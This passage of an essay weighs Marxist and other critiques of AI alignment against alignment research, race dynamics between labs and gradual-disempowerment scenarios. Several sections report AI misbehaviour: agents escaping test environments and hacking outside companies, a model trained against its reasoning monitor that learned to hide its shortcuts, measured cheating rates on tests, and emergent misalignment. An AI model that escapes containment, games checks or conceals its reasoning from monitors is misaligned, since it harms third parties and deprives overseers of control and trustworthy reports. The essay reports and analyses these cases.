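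The first two objections also confuse control over whether a system is built or run with control over what it does. A crown prince can decide whether to build an automated city without being able to predict what its software will do. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and could have cancelled the project at any time, but the agents still got out of their test environment. They did not need a will to do so, since a model that has earned rewards for passing a check may find a way to pass it that nobody intended.

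The charge of fetishism applies only to a power that would disappear if relations between people changed, so it fits some fears about AI much better than others. Saying "AI will take your job" is as misleading as blaming the power loom for the weavers' hunger, because an employer decides whether to dismiss people, and workers who owned the firm could take shorter hours instead. The charge fits less well when an AI escapes its test environment. Other owners might have tested it more carefully or given it less access, but a change of ownership alone would not have made it safe.

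### Training a model on Trotskyist texts

Unlike most of the critics, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) ran an experiment, reported in *Propaganda is All You Need*. Kronlund-Drouault hypothesizes that most large language models express what Marx called the ruling ideas, because AI companies are capitalist firms and align their models with their class interests. In this account, the models sound neutral because people take the dominant ideology for common sense.

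Kronlund-Drouault trained GPT-2 on Trotskyist writings to see how training can shift a model's politics. The closer two words' vectors are, the closer the words should be in meaning.

| Pair of words | Distance before | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin, Marx | 1,984 | 2,249 | +13% |
| communism, authoritarianism | 1,523 | 5,345 | +251% |
| fascism, capitalism | 2,199 | 385 | −82% |

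All three changes fit Trotskyist views. But Kronlund-Drouault describes the words as cherry-picked, and the published figures include no comparison with a model trained on non-political text, such as cookery books. The training also moved words unrelated to politics. Many pairs, chosen in advance, would be needed to distinguish a political effect from the general disturbance that any new training causes.

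The work also used commercial models (GPT-4, Mistral and Claude) to question other models and rate their politics. If the hypothesis is right, the commercial models share the ideology they were used to detect. Kronlund-Drouault accepts this and says that such ratings can only measure how far a model departs from the standard bias. They therefore cannot establish what that bias is.

The hypothesis also fits too many outcomes. A neutral tone counts as evidence of the dominant ideology. Kronlund-Drouault reports that xAI's Grok leans to the right and that Mistral's French models lean slightly to the left, and attributes these differences to the owner's politics and to national politics. A stricter test would be to question models about strikes, rents and nationalisation, and compare their answers with surveys of workers and business owners in the same country. If the models' answers were consistently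 closer to the owners', the hypothesis would have some support.

The experiment does support part of the second premise, because it shows that whoever trains a model can shift its associations. But the trainer did not own an AI company. The model's weights and suitable texts from the Marxists Internet Archive were both available for free. Control over a model's politics seems to depend on access to its weights and on the cost of training, and ownership matters because it usually determines both.

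A later version of the paper discusses emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Kronlund-Drouault suggests that the model had learned a direction that runs from what a society's dominant culture approves of to what it rejects. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci called this kind of cultural dominance hegemony. But some of the model's answers recommended that AI enslave humans. Socialists reject that as firmly as capitalists do, so the direction can't just measure loyalty to capitalism.

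### Allies who do not start from class

Several non-Marxist critics agree that "human values" hides a conflict. LaCroix divides the people with a stake in a system into two overlapping groups. "Shareholders" create, deploy or profit from the system, and "stakeholders" are those it affects. A system can suit shareholders very well while harming stakeholders.

LaCroix's example is predictive policing. A city wants less crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the developers train the program on past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have been. The program sends more officers to districts that already had many, the officers make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. The residents, who know best what is going wrong, have the least power to correct it.

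A Marxist would still object to where LaCroix draws the line between groups. The shareholders include data scientists, regulators, end users and consumers as well as companies. The warehouse worker typing her strike message is therefore a shareholder in the chatbot that refuses her request, alongside the people who own it. These categories work well for separating people who use a system from those who only suffer its effects, but they don't identify who can sell it or switch it off.

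LaCroix also predicts that alignment gets harder as a system becomes more general and affects more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has a narrow goal that nearly everyone concerned accepts, while a chatbot has to answer questions about strikes, divorces and elections, where people want different things. If LaCroix is right, some of the misalignment that Marxists attribute to capitalism comes from trying to serve everyone with one system, and a publicly owned chatbot for a whole country would have the same problem.

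Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, start from colonialism. The sociologist Aníbal Quijano argued that colonial hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge survived the end of colonial rule. Zhang and Lu see them in AI under three headings:

- oppression, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where automated risk scoring disproportionately targeted immigrant families
- exploitation, as in the use of badly paid workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines to label data and rate answers
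- dispossession, in which knowledge that does not fit into datasets and benchmarks stops counting as knowledge

Marxist critics object to adding up preferences even when everyone's are counted, because inequality shapes what people prefer. A person who has never had a secure job may ask for very little, and a perfectly fair average of everyone's requests would preserve those low expectations.

Zhang and Lu also warn against replacing "humanity" with blocs such as "the Global South", because a well-paid programmer and a content moderator in the same country experience AI very differently. This is close to a class analysis, but they would give more say to whoever is most exposed to harm, whereas Marxists traditionally look to workers because they can stop production. The two groups only partly overlap. For example, a family that an algorithm wrongly accuses of fraud has a strong claim to be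 heard but has no way to strike.

Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, likewise wants ethics to stop "fetishising" the individual moral agent and become political. None of these writers needs the premise that only labour creates value, or even that society has two main classes. This makes their case easier to accept but leaves them with less to say about ownership.

### What alignment researchers answer

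Some alignment researchers do not assume that people agree on values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to discover the one true morality. In later work with Geoff Keeling, which LaCroix discusses, he looked for agreement on procedure instead of values. The worker and her employer might agree on how to decide what a chatbot does about illegal strikes, even if they never agree about the strikes themselves.

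Other researchers use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Suppose 100 people rank three ways the chatbot could respond to the strike request. It could refuse, explain the law and its penalties, or draft the message.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | refuse | explain | draft |
| 35 | draft | explain | refuse |
| 25 | explain | draft | refuse |

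The same people, with the same opinions, get a different chatbot under each of three voting rules. If the response with the most first choices wins, the chatbot refuses, with 40 votes. If the top two responses go to a run-off, the 25 people whose favourite was eliminated switch to drafting, which beats refusing by 60 to 40. If every pair of responses competes head to head, explaining wins, because it beats refusing by 60 to 40 and drafting by 65 to 35.

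This is a much more precise version of the question "whose values?" than most Marxists have offered. It also supports their argument, because a company that chooses the voting rule can influence the result without changing anyone's vote.

One practical method is jury learning, in which developers train a model to predict how individual raters would judge an answer, then choose a jury from among them instead of averaging everyone. A jury of eight warehouse workers and four managers would probably judge the strike message differently from a jury of four workers and eight managers. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement from a group's written opinions, collects the members' criticisms and revises it. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot.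 Anthropic trained a test model on the resulting principles and later added one of them, about respect for disability rights, to the written principles behind its commercial model.

Anthropic also publishes those principles. The Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude's Constitution* describes an 84-page document whose central hope is that the model Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", and asks who could object to that. Probably nobody could, but agreeing on that aim doesn't settle what virtue requires. People who all want a virtuous chatbot can still disagree about whether it should draft the strike message, just as they disagree about whether good people may break unjust laws.

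| Method | What researchers concede by using it | What the owner still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fair procedure | people will go on disagreeing about values | whether to obey the outcome |
| Voting rules | an average can misrepresent a group | the rule, the options and the voters |
| Jury learning | disagreement among raters is more than noise | who sits on the jury |
| Habermas Machine | people may change their minds after discussion | what the group discusses |
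| Public vote on principles | outsiders can help to write the rules | how many of their rules to adopt |
| Published constitution | users need to know the target | what it contains and when it changes |

The middle column is a good answer to the charge that the whole field believes in a single set of human values. What remains of the Marxist case, shown in the last column, is substantial, because a thousand citizens can recommend that a chatbot help with illegal strikes but can't require it.

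LaCroix makes a different objection to fair procedures. Even if everyone accepted the decision, the developers would still have to turn it into a proxy for training, and outsiders might be unable to check the result. Both problems would remain even if the citizens owned the company.

Legislation could make the public's decisions binding without a change of ownership. If capital is a relation between people, as Marx argued, then ownership is a collection of powers, such as the power to sell a system, profit from it, set its rules and shut it down. A law that gave an elected body the power to set the rules would take away part of what the owner has, even if no shares changed hands, so it would be less of a compromise than it seems.

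### Would common ownership solve the problem?

An accident at Google is a good case for the second test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other programs to monitor this reasoning for misbehaviour. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's rule that it avoids training a model directly against these monitors, because the model could learn to hide what they are meant to detect.

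Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that broke the rule by mistake. The developers meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task, but the penalty also reached its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures for the run. Words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

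If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, so it had not become more honest about cheating.

This was a small run that did not feed into any product, so the numbers may not carry over to a full-sized model. But in a similar Google run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests the penalty was the cause.

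Nothing in this mechanism involves wages or profit. Training reduces whatever the penalty falls on, which in this case was mentions. A workers' cooperative with the same mistake in its code would have got the same result. Similarly, in 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because the plan measured output in tonnes. That measure caused the problem even if Soviet officials were, as a Marxist may say, a ruling class of their own, and an elected planning board could have made the same error.

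Comparisons between models are also a problem for the view that ownership determines a model's behaviour. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat, across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates below.

| Model | Owner | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
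| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four owners want to make a profit, so the profit motive can't explain why their models differ so much. Ownership isn't a reliable guide to how a model behaves, either. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst rate here, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on a different test, which measured whether hidden instructions in a document could hijack an agent. The age of the models or the care that went into training them may partly explain the differences.

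Every model in the table belongs to a private company, so these figures do not compare private with common ownership. Open-weight models were generally worse, but they are a poor substitute for common ownership because the public can download them but has no say in their training. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself. It has also developed benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's open model was among the worst for cheating, so the partnership does not seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor.

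TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. This would apply no matter who owned the model. Models that learn to cheat may also misbehave in other ways. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat went on to worse kinds of misbehaviour.

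Even the best score is not very reassuring. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities and gets 50 of them in a day has a 33% chance of cheating at least once that day.

### Deadlines, releases and who gets hurt

A Marxist who accepts all of this still has a good reply. The tendency to cheat may come from training, but somebody decides how long to look for it, whether to release the model anyway, and who will bear the losses if it goes wrong. Steamboat captains on American rivers in the nineteenth century sometimes weighted down their safety valves to go faster. Property had no effect on the strength of the iron, but it was often a reason the captains were in a hurry.

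The owners of AI labs have kept these decisions mostly to themselves. Google disclosed a great deal in its 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz finds the three big labs' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything in advance. They run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. That works if the people in charge care about safety, and outsiders have to hope that they do.

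The harm can also fall on people who had no part in the decision. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Gemini models had escaped from a test environment and hacked three companies. Those companies had not agreed to the test and had no say in how carefully Google ran it. A mainstream economist would call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction, and suggest making Google liable. A Marxist would add that the same few owners keep the gains.

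Common ownership would help prevent this harm only if the owners included the people at risk. A cooperative's agents could still hack a stranger's server, and members who lived on its income would have some of the same reasons as a private company to release a model early. National ownership would include more of the potential victims, but a model can do damage abroad as easily as at home. The argument about harm therefore supports Zhang and Lu's proposal, which would give a say to those who bear the risk, at least as well as it supports a change of ownership.

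Deadlines are the stronger part of the reply, because competition presses on every private developer at once, including those that would prefer to wait.

### Incomplete, ideological or impossible?

Critics often move between three claims without saying which one they are defending.

The claim that alignment research is *incomplete* is the easiest to establish. A model can do exactly what its owner intends and still harm other people, and methods for making it obey don't determine who should give the orders. LaCroix and Gabriel would accept this. It follows that the technical work needs political institutions around it, but not that the technical work is a mistake.

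To call alignment *ideological* is to claim that it presents one group's interest as everyone's and so helps to keep that group in charge. Some of the language fits, as when a company promises a "virtuous" model but decides privately what virtue requires in a strike, and so describes its own choice in universal terms. But OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and Anthropic concedes in its constitution that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with less commercial pressure. People who wanted to hide the owner's choice would not write such things. To show that alignment helps to keep that group in charge, critics need evidence that people would demand more control over AI companies if nobody talked about alignment. The Future of Life Institute's letter is evidence against that, since its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium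 if the labs refused to pause. The charge holds for particular documents, and critics should make it document by document.

Whether alignment is impossible under capitalism depends on what alignment means. If it means completely serving the interests of all people, class divisions do make it impossible, but so do differences of religion, nationality and taste. LaCroix thinks complete alignment is incoherent for any sufficiently complex system, and socialism would not change that. If alignment means that a system reliably does what its developers intend, within limits that protect everyone else, private firms have already made measurable progress. However, a cheating rate of 0.8% in a test is far from proof that a model can safely be trusted with something important.

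&&& grants that law under capitalism can assign responsibility and mitigate excesses, even though it can't abolish exploitation. An AI system that escapes human control would be an excess by any standard, so by the essay's own reasoning, law might prevent it without a revolution. To rule this out, a Marxist would have to show that competition between owners defeats every law meant to slow them down.

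## Competition and loss of control, 2024–2026

Some socialists argue that competition defeats attempts to slow AI down. They also believe that people could lose control of AI, unlike the critics who treat the fear of it as fetishism.

### Socialists who take the danger seriously

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely (2024) made this case to readers of the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He complained that the left talked about discrimination and job losses but was conspicuously quiet about the risk that advanced AI could kill everyone. He cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Most researchers who received the survey did not reply, so the worried ones may be overrepresented. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that the share was 38%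 in a large 2023 survey.

As further evidence, Lovely notes that companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while about 400 people worked full time on AI safety. Lovely also cites Google, which was alarmed by competition from OpenAI, declared a "code red" and rushed out Bard despite objections from staff, some of whom called the chatbot a pathological liar. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, doubted that "intentions particularly matter" under such pressure.

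In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a legal duty to humanity, not investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff, most employees threatened to accept, and Altman was back within a week. The board seems to have acted out of distrust of Altman, not over an immediate safety concern, so this was not a case of a safety measure being overridden for profit. But the board's legal duty gave it little protection against the investors and employees the company depended on.

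Lovely thinks socialists should recognise why capitalists will keep trying to build an obedient general AI. It would be their ideal worker because it would never tire or need a wage. He sums up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". Some people suspect the industry of inventing the fear of extinction. Lovely replies that most of the nearly 700 people who signed a 2023 statement about extinction were academics, and that only one ran a publicly traded company. But the heads of OpenAI and other leading labs also signed it, and they had more to gain from the publicity than Amazon or Apple did.

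The article found some sympathy both on the left and in the AI safety community. The socialist editor Nathan J. Robinson interviewed Lovely for *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* in Current Affairs. One reader from the AI safety community thought the article was the best case so far for a leftist audience, but worried that its references to effective altruism would put leftists off. Lovely had volunteered for that movement and disclosed a grant from one of its funds. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, published in Obsolete, he mentions friends on the left who answer that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, a reply he did not find reassuring.

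In early 2026 Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* renewed the complaint. It quotes four left-wing or literary magazines that describe language models as machines for predicting or rearranging words, and objects that a simple mechanism can still have large effects, as carbon dioxide does at only 0.04% of the atmosphere. This is a good reply. One of the magazines, *n+1*, had also predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, but it didn't. Transformer also finds it contradictory to say that bosses are replacing workers with AI and that AI can't do the work, but an employer may well accept worse work if it costs much less.

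The article's account of the left is selective. One reader objected that leftists had been criticising the unpaid use of data and the environmental harm all along. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff had also taken general AI seriously in 2019, well before most politicians did.

The British Trotskyist group Workers Power accepts even the most pessimistic forecast. Its *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies* reviews a 2025 book with nearly the same title by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI models instead of designing them, so nobody knows what goals a model has acquired, and that nobody could correct a mistake with a superintelligent one. Workers Power finds this compelling, but then attributes to the book the claim that alignment is impossible as long as capitalists monopolise AI. The book's warning, which the review quotes, covers "any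 company or group, anywhere on the planet", which would include a workers' council.

### A race between two labs

A simple game shows how competition could push labs to take risks. Suppose labs A and B have each finished a new model and can either release it at once or wait six months to test it. If both wait, each makes $5 billion. If only one releases early, it makes $8 billion and the other makes $1 billion. If both release early, they have to cut prices, and each makes $3 billion.

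Early release can also cause a disaster that costs each lab $100 billion, whichever lab is at fault. In the small-risk column below, each early release adds 1% to the chance of disaster, so it costs each lab $1 billion on average. In the large-risk column, one early release brings a 4% chance and a second raises it only to 5%, because one reckless lab is nearly as dangerous as two. The figures are invented and given in billions of dollars, with A's result first.

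| | Small risk | Large risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| A releases early, B waits | 7 and 0 | 4 and −3 |
| Both release early | 1 and 1 | −2 and −2 |

When the risk is small, A does better by releasing early whatever B does. It makes 7 instead of 5 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both release early and make 1 each, when they could have made 5 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A manager who waits on principle makes nothing, and investors will probably look for another manager. If a disaster would also cost the rest of the world $10 trillion, each early release costs outsiders an average of $100 billion, which the labs don't count.

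When the risk is large, managers' beliefs do matter. A now prefers to wait if B waits, because 5 is better than 4, but to release early if B does, because losing 2 is better than losing 3. Each lab will wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. This game, called a stag hunt, explains how someone can sincerely warn that a technology could be catastrophic and still build it. It also explains why labs might ask for a common slowdown, as several did in 2026. Hendrycks's remark about intentions therefore fits the small-risk game much better than the large-risk one.

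Real labs also compete again every few months, so each can reward the other's caution. The penalty for waiting may be smaller than in the table. For example, Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks in 2026 and stayed in business.

### What rules, taxes and ownership would change

In the small-risk game, a fine of more than $2 billion for early release would make waiting the better choice for each lab, whatever the other did. Both would then wait, so neither would pay the fine, and each would make $5 billion instead of $1 billion. Wedgwood and the other potters wanted a law on children's hours for the same reason.

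An ordinary tax on profits would not have this effect. If the government took half of every sum in the small-risk column, A would compare 3.5 with 2.5, or 0.5 with nothing, and would still release early. *The economic alignment problem* recommends taxing firms for the environmental damage they cause and limiting energy use or computing power. A similar tax on risky releases would work like the fine if somebody could estimate the risk.

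The effect of common ownership depends on who the owners are. A body that owned both labs would make both wait, because their combined result would be 10 if both waited, 7 if one released early and 2 if both did. A private monopoly would make the same choice for the same reason, but two rival workers' cooperatives would be in the same position as the two labs. Competition causes the damage in this game, and private ownership matters because it usually brings competition. A public owner does, however, have more reason than a private monopoly to count the $100 billion that falls on everyone else.

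These remedies are much weaker if states race too, because nobody can fine the American and Chinese governments the way a government can fine a lab. In 2024 Lovely answered this objection with a report that Chinese models were at least two or three years behind, and that an American slowdown would slow China too because Chinese researchers relied heavily on foreign publications. The gap has since shrunk to months. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that if only some countries restrain AI, the countries whose people have the least power may end up with the most powerful economies.

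Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would gather all powerful AI chips in monitored places and allow attacks on data centres elsewhere. Workers Power calls this utopian and dangerous. It asks why rulers who ignored thousands of papers on climate change would listen to a book about AI, and it wants workers to expropriate the companies and overthrow capitalism. But a revolution in every country with large data centres is hardly easier to achieve than a treaty, and a revolution in only one would not end the race to build AI. The Soviet Union had no shareholders but still built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in competition with the United States. Workers Power also expects AI to help socialist planning enormously, which would give a socialist government a reason to develop it quickly.

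In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, partly because each could count the other's silos by satellite. Large data centres are also hard to hide. In the game, inspection matters most when the risk is large, because each side then wants to wait and only needs to know that the other is waiting.

### Capital as a misaligned optimiser

Lovely's friends were repeating a popular comparison, which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang made in his 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Chiang discussed an imaginary AI whose only task is to pick strawberries and which destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. He wrote that technology companies already pursue growth as single-mindedly, and suspected that their executives fear such an AI because they picture it as a business like their own.

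Carissimo and Korecki (2024), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, turn the comparison into a model. They borrow the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives rewards. Capital consists of small units, such as cents. Each unit allows whoever controls it to observe something and do something, and some actions produce new units. If *r*ᵢ is the capital gained at step *i*, the total by step *t* is

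*G*ₜ = *r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ

Marx's mill owner, who spent fifteen shillings and took in eighteen, gained three in one step. The agents in the model are people, companies and nations, each trying to increase the share of capital it controls. This fits Marx's view that the circulation of capital has no limit.

It does not, however, make capital as a whole an optimiser. An optimiser has one objective, but these agents have as many as there are shares, and one agent's gain can ruin another. In the small-risk race, the labs together end up with $2 billion instead of $10 billion, which a single agent maximising their total capital would not choose. Carissimo and Korecki point out that wars and environmental damage continue although most people oppose them, and they conclude that capital has something like a will of its own. The race offers a simpler explanation, because it leads to a result that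 neither lab wanted. Believing that capital literally has a will would be an example of what Marx called fetishism.

The comparison also fails because capital can't act unless people work, buy things and enforce contracts. Mr Peel's equipment was worth little to him once his workers had left. A government can dissolve a company, and a company can't copy itself onto a server abroad. An AI system that could act without people's help would be free of these limits. Lovely was therefore right not to feel reassured. By his account, ExxonMobil knew by 1977 that its product was warming the climate, and lied to the public about it. If people find it this hard to control an organisation made up of people, they have little reason to expect that an AI system will be easier to control.

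### When owners no longer need workers

In September 2026 Lovely published *Obsolete*, a book about AI companies' attempt to replace human labour. Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), opens with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give hard problems to Claude, which usually solves them within minutes. He doesn't mind getting the solutions, but it bothers him that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority.

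Kulveit and colleagues, who come from AI safety research and do not argue from Marx, think a whole society could lose control without any AI rebelling, if its people were no longer needed. In their account, economies and states serve people tolerably well mainly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can also vote, strike or boycott, but these methods lose force when nobody needs the people who use them, as when a warehouse can keep running through a strike.

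The process they describe needs no conspiracy:

1. Firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms in which people check everything.
2. Wages become a smaller part of income, so there is less profit in producing what workers want to buy.
3. The state gets more of its revenue from AI profits and less from people's work, so it has less reason to educate people or listen to them.
4. Machines replace police officers and soldiers who might have refused an order.

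People could lose control even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. In the mild version, people stay comfortable but lose most of their influence. In the severe version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on revenue from a resource such as oil and can neglect its citizens. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make this comparison their main argument. They expect companies to stop hiring entry-level workers first and then to lay off more senior ones. Work would matter less and wealth more, until nobody could improve their position by working. Norway, an obvious counterexample, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen in a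 state that needs neither.

A Marxist would object that being needed has never been enough to secure good treatment. American cotton planters depended on the people they enslaved and still treated them brutally. As Caffentzis stressed, workers gain from being needed only if they can also refuse to work, and refusing usually requires them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore too generous when they call present economies "fairly aligned" with what people want. The objection doesn't weaken their prediction, though, because refusing achieves nothing once the work gets done without the workers.

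The prediction is awkward for Marxists because if AI ends employers' dependence on workers, workers lose the power they were supposed to use to change society. *The Communist Manifesto* calls workers the gravediggers of the bourgeoisie because industry brings together the people it depends on. Workers Power wants strikes against job losses and AI surveillance, but these can succeed only while employers still need the strikers.

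Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to the prospect of advanced AI before it arrives, and the resulting conflict could change the course of events more than the technology does. People had already marched against AI in San Francisco in July 2026. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes and protests at some length and argue that AI will make them less effective. But their argument concerns a later stage, which people could prevent by acting earlier.

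### Class, the state and remedies

*The economic alignment problem* reaches similar conclusions from post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who expects AI to make a few people richer and most people poorer and blames capitalism for this. The paper also contends that developing general AI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. But developers train models to predict text, pass tests and give answers that raters prefer, not to pursue exponential growth. The race between companies, which the paper also describes, is a more plausible link between growth and danger.

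The paper recommends "satisficing", or meeting several needs well enough instead of maximising one quantity. This is sensible advice for an economy but not a complete solution for an AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips might still seize enormous resources to check that it had counted correctly.

| | Who gains power | Main remedy |
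|---|---|---|
| Workers Power | capitalists and rival states, unless AI escapes them | expropriation under workers' and users' control |
| Kulveit and colleagues | institutions that no longer need people, and perhaps AI itself | human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, stronger democracy, agreements between countries |
| Drago and Laine | whoever controls AI | spreading AI widely and strengthening democracy |
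| *The economic alignment problem* | large technology companies | resource caps, not-for-profit labs, public or international ownership |

The main disagreement about class is over whether owners would keep their power. Marxists mostly assume they would. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to manufacturers. Owners who leave every decision to AI could lose control of it too, and alignment research would then protect them as well as their workers. Drago and Laine worry more about AI that obeys its owners perfectly. They want to save a capitalism that rewards people for being useful to one another, but Marxists doubt that workers ever got a fair share of the reward.

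The writers also disagree about how far to trust the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments taxed AI and paid everyone an income, as many people hope, citizens would depend on a state that did not depend on them. The same objection applies to nationalisation, because a socialist government that got all its revenue from its own AI would also be a rentier state. Workers Power could answer that it wants workers and users to control the technology directly, but a data centre that runs itself has no workers, and its users would need some other way to enforce their decisions.

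*The economic alignment problem* argues that guaranteed jobs in areas such as education and mental health are preferable to a basic income because people need a purpose as well as money. Such jobs might also preserve some bargaining power for workers, but only where the people who depend on a teacher or carer would not accept a machine instead.

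## Would different owners build different AI?

Most of these remedies would give AI new owners or put new limits on the current ones. That might produce a different kind of AI, or it might only change who benefits from the same machines. If relations of production shape machines, as Panzieri and Noble argued, different relations should produce different machines, and there should be some examples.

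### Taylor's system in Soviet factories

Lenin (1914), in *The Taylor System*, described how American efficiency experts filmed a mechanic at work for a day. They gave him a higher bench, so he no longer had to bend down, and a boy to hand him each part. Within days he was assembling a machine in a quarter of the time. His pay rose by half at most, and later fell back. His pay per machine therefore dropped to 37.5% of the old figure, and then to 25%.

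A bench that saves bending makes the job easier, so Lenin can't have been right that workers under this system worked four times as hard. A workers' cooperative would also want the bench but would probably reject the pay cut. Lenin expected workers' committees to take over such methods one day and cut working time by three quarters.

In April 1918, with his party in power, Lenin called Taylor's system a mixture of "refined brutality" and great scientific achievements. He wanted Russia to teach it and "adapt it to our own ends". Krupskaya (1921), a Bolshevik educator and Lenin's wife, also thought workers could use it to shorten their hours.

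Alexander Bogdanov, an old rival of Lenin's, disagreed with him about Taylorism. According to *Soviet Taylorism Revisited* (Sochor, 1981), Bogdanov warned that the system would divide the best workers from the average ones, dull people's senses and increase the number of supervisors. Their disagreement still divides Marxists. For Lenin the main question was who controlled a technique, while Bogdanov thought that workers would have to rework the science and technology they inherited before it could serve them.

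Lenin backed Aleksei Gastev, a former "worker-poet". *Alexei Gastev and the Soviet Controversy over Taylorism, 1918–1924* (Bailes, 1977) describes his career. Gastev founded the Central Labour Institute, which studied simple motions such as hitting a chisel with a hammer. He wanted to spread the best methods by "administrative order", without factory meetings. His opponent Platon Kerzhentsev accused him of ignoring class, but Sochor points out that Kerzhentsev's side proposed no fundamental change in the work or in who gave the orders.

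Peci (2009), in *Taylorism in the socialism that really existed*, concludes that Taylorism strongly influenced the course of Soviet socialism. The Soviet case is a weak test of the theory, though, because the state took over the factories but the party left managers in charge, so ownership changed much more than control of the work did. Many factories also never applied Taylor's methods properly and just demanded more output. The case counts against the idea that state ownership is enough to change how people work, but it offers little evidence about what workers' control would have produced.

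### Cybersyn

The designers in Chile did try to build something new. Salvador Allende's government had nationalised many firms and was having trouble running them. In 1971 it brought in Stafford Beer, a British consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Under the plan, Cybersyn, factories sent a few figures a day by telex to a computer in Santiago, and a program compared them with a forecast. If a figure looked wrong, the program alerted the factory first, and would alert higher levels only if the factory failed to solve the problem within a set time.

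A system built purely for head office would have alerted it at once, so the delay is a difference in design that came from a political aim. Control on the shop floor changed less. The historian Eden Medina found in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that the engineers who modelled the factories talked mostly to managers. The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against Allende and officials used it to direct the trucks still running. But telex was ordinary office equipment, and any government could have used it that way.

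In *Dark Tech and Project Cybersyn*, Belshaw mentions American interference and internal political tensions among the project's difficulties. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before the whole system was in regular use, so nobody knows whether the factories would have kept their autonomy once officials in Santiago could see their figures every day.

### Ambivalent technology

The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg takes a position between Lenin's and Bogdanov's. He calls technology ambivalent rather than neutral, meaning that it can develop in several directions, depending on who has a say in its design, but can't serve every purpose as it stands. Workers could therefore take over the machines they inherit and use them to build different ones.

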